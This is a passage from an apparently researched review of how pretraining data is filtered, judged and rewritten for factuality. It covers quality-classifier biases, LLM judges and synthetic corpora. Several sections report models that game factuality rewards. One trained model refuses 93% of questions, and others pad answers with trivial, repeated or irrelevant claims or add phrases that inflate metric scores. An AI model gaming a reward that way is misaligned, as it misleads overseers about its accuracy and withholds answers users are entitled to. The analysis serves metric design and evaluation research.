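Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz changed pages' scores while leaving their content largely the same. They had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add nothing new and change the length by at most 10%. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from NemoCurator, a set of data-filtering tools.

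| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, restyled | Pages that passed only after restyling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The figures in the last column use a threshold of 3 and come from the body of the paper, but the abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu. The paper's table can't resolve the discrepancy because it contains only mean scores, which don't determine how many pages cross the threshold. For example, the mean rose more for NemoCurator Nemotron than for FineWeb-Edu, yet fewer pages crossed. We can conclude only that the figure was about 5 to 7% across the three classifiers. That is a large effect for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens.

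One of the pages was a personal account of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. Its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76 after the model gave it a heading and replaced "I" with "the user". FineWeb-Edu's procedure rounds 2.76 to 3, so the restyled page would enter the corpus. The score of a post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, still too low to pass. The score of a lesson on binary code, already 4.17, barely changed.

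Some of the increase in the educational-value rating may be deserved, because the labelling prompt rewards clear organisation and the rewritten pages are tidier. But tidying a page does not make its claims more accurate. The rewriting model may also have made small factual changes, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that its output must contain some inaccuracies. They warn that people could use such restyling to get propaganda into a training corpus.

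To find out whether the problem came from the large model's ratings, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students rate 100 pages by the same criteria, three students to a page. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1's, which suggests that the small classifiers had learned from ratings that were too high.

However, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz drew the 100 pages from those whose scores had changed most after restyling, and chose equal numbers with each of Llama's ratings. High ratings are rare on the web, so this sample contained unusually many of them. If S = T + E, a highly rated page probably has a positive error, so a second rater would tend to score it lower even if Llama were right on average. The gap of 0.77 may therefore be much larger than the gap for ordinary pages.

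### What the filters select

Many filters work like GPT-3's, with a classifier that learns to distinguish a small set of good documents from ordinary web pages. It is natural to assume that such a filter finds the web pages most like the good set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is not quite what happens. For a page x, an ideal classifier gives the score

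s(x) = p_good(x) / [p_good(x) + p_web(x)],

where p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of such a page in the good set and on the web. A page scores well if it is much more common in the good set than on the web, even if it is rare in both. Suppose ordinary explanations make up 10% of the good set and 10% of the web, while worked exercises make up 1% and 0.01%. The explanations score 0.5 and the exercises 0.99. A strict filter would keep the exercises and drop the explanations, although explanations are ten times as common in the good set.

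Nait Saada and colleagues pretrained models with 350 million parameters on pages selected using several good sets. Stricter filtering usually improved accuracy on ARC's easier questions. But for most good sets, stricter filtering improved the models' prediction of text from the good set only up to a point, then made it worse. With two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages predicted the good set less well than a model trained on unfiltered text.

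They found the reason by dividing one good set into ten parts by score. Stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the documents that looked least like web text, but made prediction of those that looked most like web text much worse. In effect, the filter had selected part of the good set too. This improved benchmark results because that part resembled the benchmark's questions more closely than the rest did.

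Filtering with a classifier can even work better than training directly on the good documents used to build it. Nait Saada and colleagues took the highest-scoring fifth of their web corpus as a new good set, large enough to train on without repetition. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the set to train another classifier, and a model trained on the top 1% of pages it selected reached 53.8%. They recommend using such filters to remove bad pages at scale, and advise against keeping only a tiny top-scoring fraction.

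Two of their other results fit the explanations for the decline Gao found. When the good set consisted of mathematical web pages, very strict filtering lowered accuracy, probably because the remaining pages were too specialised. When the good set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, the classifier gave shorter pages higher scores because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages.

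Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the scores put pages in a sensible order of quality. If they did, training on better pages should help a model even when it predicts worse ones. This was mostly true when the researchers made text worse by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but not when they ranked pages with the OpenOrca classifier. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on that top 5%, possibly because the middling pages were more varied.

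### Pages that look like benchmark questions

If a filter favours text that resembles benchmarks, higher benchmark scores are weaker evidence that the corpus is better in general. Godey and colleagues tested whether filters do this by mixing 35 questions from three benchmarks, with their answers, into 99,965 ordinary FineWeb pages. Four quality classifiers then ranked all 100,000 documents.

The classifier of DCLM, another filtered web corpus, ranked every question from MMLU and the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked these questions high, while the one Godey and colleagues built did not particularly favour them. The difference probably comes from the training examples. DCLM's classifier was trained on instructions with answers and popular explanations on Reddit, which often have the same form as a benchmark question with its solution. FineWeb-Edu's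 prompt specified material suitable for schools.

A quality filter can increase the share of a corpus made up of benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web. If the filter keeps the top 5% of pages and all the leaked questions are among them, their share rises by a factor of 20. Godey and colleagues estimate that 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in the training data of OLMo 2, which used DCLM's classifier, and 1% in that of the first OLMo, which used a different classifier. The estimate is rough because some questions are generic, such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

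OLMo 2 7B scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in OLMo 2's data than on the other MMLU questions, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.4 points higher. Memorisation may explain part of this, but Godey and colleagues note that these questions could also be easier.

One research team designed its own filter to favour well-written text over educational text. The models trained on the filtered data, with up to 24 billion parameters, did worse on benchmarks than most comparable models, but a judge model generally rated their writing more highly. Neither measure shows whether the models' statements were more often true or easier to check.

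### Whether large models need a filter

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, question whether filtering is necessary when computing power is plentiful. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models on each version, repeating the text many times, until further training stopped helping or they reached the limit of their computing budget.

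Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted three other corpora, including FineWeb-Edu, best when trained on the unfiltered text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions, and seemed likely to do so however long it trained. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues also tried it with 100 million. The unfiltered text still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

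This does not contradict the gains from FineWeb-Edu. Penedo and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of tokens, the relevant comparison for a developer with only enough compute to train on part of the web. Mohri and colleagues compared the best results that a fixed supply of text could give with unlimited compute. For their full collection of 240 trillion tokens, they predict that unfiltered text would begin to outperform text selected by a common filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far, so filtering remains useful for now. The prediction is also a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

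Mohri and colleagues also added documents of random letters, or real documents with their words in random order, to the training data. Large models trained for long enough did about as well as they did without these documents. The shuffled documents even helped, presumably because they still showed which words occur together.

Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that falsehoods in well-written text are a different matter. A model trained often enough on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will probably learn it. To estimate how common such errors are, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 refuted it. The ratio of supporting to refuting pages was higher in the other three subjects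 they report. All four are established academic subjects, and the share of false pages may be higher for disputed or commercial topics.

They also derive when a filter helps, assuming that a large, well-trained model gives each answer a probability equal to its share among similar training examples. If a share p of the examples is right, and the filter has the false acceptance and false rejection rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ defined earlier, the probability of the right answer after filtering is

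p / [p + (1 − p) × ρ⁺ / (1 − ρ⁻)].

Filtering helps only if the filter accepts right examples at a higher rate than wrong ones (J > 0). In medical genetics, about 92% of the pages that took a position were right. A filter that keeps 9% of both the right and the wrong pages leaves this share at 92%, however much junk it removes. If the filter keeps only 3% of the wrong pages, the share rises to 97%. If the wrong pages are more polished and the filter keeps 12% of them, the share falls to 90%. Developers could measure these rates by fact-checking a sample of the pages their filter accepts and rejects.

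## Letting a model judge or rewrite the training text

A quality classifier can only keep or discard existing pages, but a larger language model can also rewrite a passage, or compare several versions to produce a training signal for the model being pretrained. Developers can use these methods to try to improve accuracy during pretraining, but the results depend on how well the larger model detects false statements.

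### A judge inside pretraining

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called self-improving pretraining, in which a finished assistant model helps to train a new one. For the factuality experiment, the researchers continued pretraining a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters on SlimPajama, a cleaned corpus of mostly web text.

At each step, a program takes the opening of a document and the 128 tokens that follow it. The model in training reads only the opening and writes 16 continuations, each 128 tokens long. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, judges each continuation by comparing it with the original one. The reward is 1 if the judge finds no hallucination, 0.5 if it finds a possible one and 0 if it finds a definite one.

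The judge also compares every pair of the 16 continuations and picks the more coherent one. This takes 120 comparisons per document, and each continuation's share of wins is added to its score as a second reward. A continuation without errors that wins 9 of its 15 comparisons scores 1.6, while one with a possible error that wins 14 scores 1.43. The last step is direct preference optimisation, the method behind Quote-Tuning, with the highest-scoring continuation as the preferred text and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected text.

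The original text is only a reference for the judge, and the model does not learn to predict it. The prompt tells the judge to assume that the original is accurate, so an error on a web page could lower the reward for a correct continuation, although the judge may also use its general knowledge. Under the prompt, plausible content does not count as a hallucination even if it is off-topic or odd, so a continuation can get the full factuality reward without making any claim that a reader could check.

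### What the factuality score contains

Tan and colleagues compared the result with the starting model and with a model that had continued ordinary next-token training on the same corpus.

| Test | Starting model | Ordinary continued training | Training with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing web text | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 |
| FActScore prompts, win rate | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 |
| HaluEval dialogue, win rate | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
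| HaluEval questions, win rate | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| HaluEval summaries, win rate | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 |
| TruthfulQA, single true answer | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
| TruthfulQA, probability on true answers | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 |
| Weighted average | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |

The paper reports a relative gain of 36.2% over standard pretraining, but that figure is measured against the starting model ((57.6 − 42.3) / 42.3 = 0.362). The model given ordinary continued training is the fairer baseline, because it was also trained on SlimPajama. Against that baseline, the gain is (57.6 − 44.0) / 44.0 = 0.309, or 30.9%.

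Neither percentage means that the model makes a third fewer errors. Four of the seven test scores are win rates, in which the judge decides which of two answers is more faithful to the facts. The starting model is the opponent, so it scores about 50 by construction. Even the FActScore result is a win rate here, not a share of supported claims. The average of these win rates and the multiple-choice scores has no natural unit.

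The factuality average also looks odd for a larger model. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters does far better than the starting model on standard benchmarks (63.1 against 47.6) and wins 70.5% of the FActScore comparisons. But it scores only 8 to 15 on the three HaluEval tests, which pulls its factuality average down to 26.3. It seems unlikely that this model is so much less factual than one a sixth of its size. The HaluEval scores probably also depend on something other than factuality, such as the format of the answers.

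### The same model as teacher and examiner

GPT-OSS-120B supplied the factuality reward and also scored the five tests that involve generated text. It scored the continuations of web text with the same prompt it used for the reward. Some of the gain on these tests may therefore come from the trained model learning what this judge scores highly.

A smaller experiment shows how much it could matter when the same model is the judge in both training and evaluation. Tan and colleagues trained two models for general quality, one with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and the other with a Llama model they had fine-tuned for the job. In quality comparisons with the starting model, all judged by GPT-OSS-120B, the first won 84.3% and the second 72.1%. On standard benchmarks, which need no judge, they averaged 51.1 and 49.6.

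TruthfulQA's multiple-choice tests don't need a judge either. The first measures how often the model gives the one true option a higher probability than any false one. The second measures the share of probability that goes to true answers when there are several. Training with the judge raised these scores by 6.2 and 7.0 points over ordinary continued training, and the first gain amounts to about 50 more correct answers out of 817. This is the best evidence that the method made the model more truthful and not only better at producing text the judge rates highly, though TruthfulQA covers a narrow range of common misconceptions.

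When the model wrote eight continuations per document instead of four, the judge's factuality average rose from 48.8 to 56.9, while both TruthfulQA scores rose by less than a point. Going from eight to sixteen raised the factuality average by 0.7 points and the TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 and 4.5. The judge's scores may reflect improvements that TruthfulQA does not test, but a developer who watched only those scores would have misjudged which increase in continuations produced most of the TruthfulQA gains.

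The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B judging quality alone, with 16 continuations per document, won 86.3% of its quality comparisons, but its factuality average was 43.6, about the same as without a judge. This counts against the suspicion that the judge simply rates highly any text it has shaped, and suggests that the factuality reward did add something.

Tan and colleagues tested candidate judges on 200 SlimPajama passages. Without a reference text, GPT-OSS-120B found definite hallucinations in 21.0% of the original passages, and GPT-4o, which did best in a manual inspection, found them in 2.0%. The two models were closer when they had the original as a reference, finding definite hallucinations in 54.8% and 62.5% of a model's continuations. The wording of the prompt largely determines what counts as an error, and it made a larger difference than the choice between these judges. GPT-OSS-120B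 found definite hallucinations in 93.4% of the continuations with the strictest prompt and 43.4% with the most lenient one.

### Safe and meaningless text

Tan and colleagues used rewritten text in their safety experiments, but not in their factuality or quality experiments. To produce it, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to copy safe continuations exactly and replace unsafe ones. The opening of each document is left unchanged, so the model in training still learns how to respond to unsafe text. The rewriter's prompt also includes an instruction to correct factual errors, but the researchers trained and validated the rewriter on safety, quality and copying.

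The main safety result, a rise in the safety score from 76.9 to 91.1, came from a judge choosing among the original continuation and 16 generated ones. Adding the rewritten continuation to the candidates gave a lower score, 88.9. Rewrites were more useful when the researchers trained the same model from scratch. Pretraining on the rewrites gave a safety score of 96.7, compared with 85.2 for ordinary pretraining on unsafe documents, but general quality was equally poor in both cases. When the judge chose between a rewrite and the model's own continuation, safety reached 97.5, and the win rate for quality on ordinary text rose from 1.3% to 32.4%.

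In one comparison, the researchers left out the judge and fine-tuned the model on a single continuation of its own for each document, so nothing in the training rewarded safe output. The model collapsed into meaningless sequences of words or symbols. It still got the highest safety score, 99.5, because meaningless text is rarely offensive. It won 2.0% of quality comparisons on ordinary text, and its average on standard benchmarks fell from 47.6 to 29.5.

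A factuality test has the same gap. Gibberish would pass because it contains no false claims, and so would true but irrelevant claims. This is a good reason to combine the factuality reward with a quality reward, as Tan and colleagues did. Improving a model on one criterion can also make it worse on another. The main safety model averaged 38.0 on factuality, compared with 40.8 after ordinary training on the same documents.

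### Rewriting whole documents

Other developers rewrite documents before training, or have a model write new ones. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a judge model checked 10,000 documents from each of three sources. It found factual errors in 1.81% of real documents, 15.09% of synthetic documents from a smaller experiment, and 8.65% of synthetic documents from a larger experiment, which trained the writing model on more real text. About a third of the documents in each group made no claims that could be true or false. Excluding those documents raises the error rates to about 2.6%, 23.0% and 12.7%.

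Rewritten text can still improve a model's score on factual tests. In *Recycling the Web*, adding rewritten pages to the best tenth of a web corpus raised the first TruthfulQA score from 18.5% to 21.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 23.4% to 26.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Scores on a group of general-knowledge tests rose by 1.7 points for the smaller model and 3.0 for the larger. The rewritten pages may have contained new errors, but they evidently made true information easier to learn.

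Benchmark averages detect such errors poorly. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter models on equal parts of original and rewritten web text. Turning pages into mathematical word problems worked best, with an average score of 15.31 compared with 13.77 for the best unrewritten corpus. Rewriting with a 27-billion-parameter model worked no better than rewriting with a 1-billion-parameter model (14.76 against 15.31). The larger model presumably made fewer mistakes. If so, either the smaller model's extra mistakes did little harm or the benchmarks didn't detect the harm.

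A stricter approach is to have the model write from a trusted passage. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model writes questions about a passage, and another answers them with the passage in its input. About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, because a model trained only on confident answers would learn to always give one.

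The researchers pretrained models from scratch on SYNTH and asked each about 500 subjects from the source articles. A judge model compared every claim with the article. Of the claims that the article confirmed or refuted, 79.3% were correct for a 600-million-parameter SYNTH model and 65.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on over 200 times as many tokens. The article neither confirmed nor refuted about half of each model's claims.

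The choice of subjects favoured SYNTH, so the researchers also tested 600 Wikipedia articles that its corpus had left out. On subjects in the corpus, a SYNTH model with 13 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active per token, declined to answer 20% of the time and had a precision of 82% when it did answer. On the omitted articles, it declined 67% of the time and its precision fell to 62%. A model of the same active size trained on web text declined for 7% of the omitted articles and kept a precision of 81%. Grounded text can make a small model accurate about the subjects it covers, and refusals on other subjects spare readers some checking, but broad coverage still matters.

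SYNTH's reasoning text also contains symbols for certainty and doubt. When the 13-billion-parameter model's reasoning contained more symbols of doubt than of certainty, the average share of supported claims was 41%, compared with 50% when symbols of certainty were more common. The difference is modest, but it can help readers decide which answers to check first.

### How accurate the selection must be

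Instead of correcting synthetic text, a developer can generate a lot of it and keep the part that a checker accepts. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how accurate the checker has to be. In their theory, a model assigns one of two labels to each example, and a share p of its labels is wrong. The checker keeps right labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. These are the same as 1 − ρ⁻ and ρ⁺ in the notation for a checker's two errors. A new model then trains on the labels that remain. With unlimited data, it becomes perfectly accurate if

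p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and it learns the exact opposite of the right labels if p is larger. The formula looks abstract, but it only requires that right labels outnumber wrong ones after selection.

A checker can meet this requirement while making many mistakes. The judge model in the MATH-500 example accepted 83.8% of right answers and 33.6% of wrong ones. This puts the limit on the share of wrong labels at 1 / (1 + 0.336/0.838) = 0.71, so in this idealised setting the new model could still learn the truth if 70% of the original labels were wrong. Without selection, the limit is 50%. However, the result assumes that the checker's errors are spread evenly, so it does not cover the coherent errors discussed earlier.

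Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that computes the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which a program can check exactly. The model's answers were within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices. But the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the model's own probabilities could not be used to pick out the good answers.

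The researchers then trained new models on up to 10 million of these answers. Without selection, the new model did worse than the one that had generated its data, even with 50 times as many examples as the original had trained on. Selecting answers with a perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy. Selection began to help when the checker still let through about 54% of the wrong answers, which puts the limit 1 / (1 + ψ/φ) at 0.65. The original model's error rate was about 0.80, so according to the theory the checker should have needed to be stricter. By the same figures, about two-thirds of the selected answers were still wrong by the 1% standard. Many of them were near misses, since 66.9% of the original answers were within 2% of the truth, and a model still learns something from a near miss.

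A stronger model is not always a better checker. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to summarise news articles, had it summarise a larger set of articles, and tried three ways of selecting the best summaries for training. Selection by overlap with human summaries worked best. Selecting the summaries that Llama 2 itself considered most probable also improved on the original model. Selection by a fine-tuned Llama 3, which writes better summaries, was about as good as a random choice. A developer therefore needs to measure φ and ψ on the text in question, and cannot infer them from how well the judge does the task.

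### Repeated selection by a biased checker

The theorem covers a single round of selection. Yi and colleagues showed that over repeated rounds, a model may improve at first but ends up at the checker's estimate.

Their one-dimensional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a model has to estimate an average whose true value is 10, from measurements with a standard deviation of 1. The checker accepts only values between 9.1 and 11.1. The middle of this range is 10.1, so the checker has a small bias. In each round, the model generates a very large number of values around its current estimate m, and the average of the accepted ones becomes the new estimate:

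new estimate = m + [φ(9.1 − m) − φ(11.1 − m)] / [Φ(11.1 − m) − Φ(9.1 − m)].

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, not the acceptance rate above, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The table covers three models with different starting estimates.

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.50 | 10.22 | 10.13 | 10.11 | 10.10 |
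| 9.80 | 10.01 | 10.07 | 10.09 | 10.10 |
| 10.02 | 10.08 | 10.09 | 10.10 | 10.10 |

The first model improves each round until it levels off. The second is almost exactly right after one round, then gets less accurate. The third was already more accurate than the checker, so every round makes it worse. Each round cuts a model's distance from 10.1 to about 29% of what it was. A stricter checker that accepted only values from 9.6 to 10.6 would cut it to about 8%, but the models would still approach 10.1.

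On average, the outcome depends on how much real data the model started with. With n real measurements, the expected squared error is 1/n at the start, about 0.005 + 0.085/n after one round, and 0.01 in the long run. With fewer than 100 measurements, selection makes the model permanently more accurate. Between 100 and about 180, the model improves in the first round but later becomes worse than it was at the start. Above about 180, even the first round does harm, so a checker that is good enough to improve a weak model may damage a strong one.

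Results also depended on the checker when Yi and colleagues retrained a model that generates images of handwritten digits. The model improved more with checkers trained on more real images, while with weaker checkers it plateaued early or got worse. The theory assumes a fixed checker, whereas Tan and colleagues envision a cycle in which a model from one round helps to train the next. A new judge could be less biased than the old one, but if it learned mainly from text that the old one preferred, it might well make the same mistakes. Evidence from outside the cycle would be the natural way to correct them.

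### Human-written facts or the model's own

A model can check its own training text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares an outside check with one that reads the internal activity of the model in training. The study concerns post-training. It fine-tuned three assistants, each with about 7 billion parameters, to write biographies, summarise plots and explain medical terms.

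The researchers took training text from Wikipedia articles and the model's own answers, split it into separate claims, and filtered them. The external filter kept a claim if a fact-checking program found support for it in the Wikipedia article. The internal filter was a simple classifier that predicted from the model's activations whether a claim was supported. The classifier was trained on the program's labels for claims about other subjects, such as 250 people set aside from the biographies. A language model then merged the remaining claims into new training answers, or substituted a refusal if none remained.

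Filtering shortens answers, and short answers tend to contain a smaller share of errors. The researchers therefore kept the same number of claims in each version, and added a version with randomly chosen claims. The table shows the percentage of supported claims in biographies of new people, with the results for Mistral in the last two columns.

| Training text | Mistral | Llama 2 | Gemma | Claims per answer | Refusals |
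|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6 | 31.6 | 25.5 | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9 | – | 42.6 | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Own answers, random claims | 53.4 | 42.2 | 43.3 | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own answers, external filter | 69.5 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own answers, internal filter | 76.6 | 65.9 | 62.1 | 10.5 | 29.3% |

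The missing value is for Llama 2, whose internal filter rejected every claim from Wikipedia.

Training on the model's own filtered answers worked better than training on true, human-written text. The internal filter also worked better than the external one, although its training text contained more errors. The program behind the external filter also scored the final answers, which should have given that filter an advantage.

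The study's explanation is that Wikipedia contains many facts the model does not know. Fine-tuning on them may teach it to make specific claims about unfamiliar subjects, so that it invents details about other people. Consistent with this, the internal filter's advantage was generally largest for subjects that are rare in a public web corpus. Another explanation is that vague claims are easier to support, since the claims that only the internal filter accepted were usually shorter and less detailed than those that only the external filter accepted.

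Random selection alone raised Mistral's score from 29.6% to 53.4%, about half the total gain. Much of the improvement therefore came from writing less and refusing more often. Multiplying the number of claims by the share supported gives about 19 supported claims per biography before fine-tuning and 8 with the internal filter. The number of unsupported claims fell from about 44 to 2 or 3. A reader checking every claim has far less work and far fewer errors to find, but learns less about the person.

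## What models learn when a fact-checking score is the target

Developers can make a fact-checking score a training target by rewarding a model for high scores in post-training or by using the score to choose training text. Evidence on the effects comes mainly from post-training and from tests of the scores themselves. None of the studies in this section used such a score to select a pretraining corpus.

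Some of the evidence should still carry over to corpus selection. A score that gives too much credit to safe or repetitive text will do so for web pages as well as for a model's answers. Suppose 10% of the candidate pages consist mostly of safe generalities, and 80% of these pass a fact-checking filter, compared with 20% of the other pages. These pages then make up 31% of the selection, even though nobody wrote them to fool the checker.

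Measuring the size of the effect requires a separate test. In reinforcement learning, a model writes new answers throughout training and can drift towards whatever scores well, including kinds of text that are rare on the web. A filter can only select from existing text, and a model trained on the selected text might learn the facts without the padding. A direct test would be to pretrain the same model on two corpora drawn from the same pages, one selected by the score and one selected at random with similar topics and lengths, and then compare the two models' answers using a checker that was not used for the selection.

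### How an answer can gain precision and say less

Suppose a user asks about Ada Whitlock, a composer invented for this example, and a model's answer makes ten claims. A fact-checking system finds support for six of them: her profession, nationality, home town, best-known opera, birth year and teacher. It finds no support for two early works, a prize and the year of her death.

The model can raise its factual precision by dropping five hard claims: the teacher, the birth year, the early works and the prize. It can then repeat safe claims in other words, for example that she wrote music. Finally, it can add true statements about orchestras and opera in general. The table also shows F₁@K, which combines precision with a target number of supported claims, here K = 10.

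| Version of the answer | Supported claims | Factual precision | F₁@K | Different supported facts about Whitlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 10 | 60% | 60% | 6 |
| Five hard claims dropped | 4 of 5 | 80% | 53% | 4 |
| Three safe claims repeated | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 78% | 4 |
| Twelve irrelevant claims added | 19 of 20 | 95% | 97% | 4 |

F₁@K penalises the dropped claims but rewards the repetition and the padding. The final version has one unsupported claim instead of four, which is an improvement, but a reader who wants to check all of it has twice as many claims to look up and learns less about Whitlock.

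### Refusing the hard questions

A model can avoid hard claims altogether by refusing to answer. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found a clear case when they tested a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained with a method called KnowRL. The method gives a reward of 2 for a correct short answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is

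2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

which exceeds the reward for refusing only if p is above two-thirds.

On 500 short factual questions, the starting model refused to answer 10.2% and the trained model refused 93.0%. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two, but reported accuracy rose from 2.0% (9 of 449 attempts) to 5.7% (2 of 35) because the calculation leaves out refusals. The additional refusals did prevent about 400 wrong answers, but the higher score does not mean that training improved the model's factual knowledge.

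### Trivial and repeated claims

Jiang and colleagues tested how far trivial and repeated claims can inflate factual precision. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and the much older and weaker GPT-2 to write two deliberately bad kinds of biography. One kind stated only what is obvious about almost anyone, and the other kept repeating the easiest facts.

Jiang and colleagues then scored the biographies with FActScore, with and without CORE, their correction for such padding. CORE selects which claims to check. It gives each claim c the weight

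w(c) = −log P(c | generic statements about the subject),

where the generic statements are ones such as "this person exists". A claim that is 95% likely given such statements has a weight of 0.05, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. CORE then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. If an answer says that Whitlock was a composer and that she composed music, at most one of the two claims counts.

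| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the correction, GPT-2's trivial biographies scored much higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

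Padding can even hide new errors. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough added sentences, the corrupted biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but they never outscored the originals when CORE was used.

Jiang and colleagues trained the models to write bad text on purpose, so the experiment shows that the score can be inflated but not that a model rewarded for the score would learn to inflate it the same way. CORE's weights may also fail to discount true statements about another subject. A fact about orchestras might keep a high weight because it can be surprising given only that Whitlock exists. CORE can address this by multiplying the weight by a language model's yes-or-no judgement of relevance.

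### Phrases without content

Some scores rise when text that makes no claim about the subject is added to a summary. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six programs that judge whether a document supports a summary of it. They tried adding the phrase "the document discusses", which they chose after looking for word pairs common in high-scoring summaries. They also tried adding a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document.

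Adding either phrase to a summary raised the scores four programs gave it by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Correcting real errors raised scores by a similar amount. In one hand-picked example, the program AlignScore gave 0.33 to a sentence about the release date of the PlayStation 4, and 0.76 to the same sentence followed by an assurance that the document supported it.

The phrases had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, a language model prompted to act as the judge, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the document. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents altered to contradict well-known facts. In 3.1% of these cases, it rated a factually true but unsupported summary above one that the document supported. With unaltered documents, it rated the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases.

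These programs score whole summaries or sentences, whereas FActScore and VeriScore first extract separate claims, so the same phrases may not raise their scores. But developers use such programs to check synthetic text against its sources, and a filter built on one could favour documents with stock phrases about their own reliability.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, studied what a model learns when precision is the reward. They post-trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to reason before answering, first by fine-tuning it on example answers and then by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes four answers to each question. If an answer has T claims and VeriScore finds support for F of them, the reward is

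F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × win.

The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. In the third, "win" is 1 if a judge model chooses the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues intended this term to keep answers relevant.

The first term alone favours padding. Adding a claim with probability q of being supported raises the term's expected value whenever q is greater than F / (T + 1). For an answer with 14 supported claims (F) out of 20 (T), the threshold is 67%. Adding a specific claim with a 60% chance of being supported would therefore lower the expected value, while adding a generality that is almost certain to be supported would raise it.

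Early in their work, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

The table shows the effect of each term, averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons, judged by GPT-4o, in which the trained model beat the original model.

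| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

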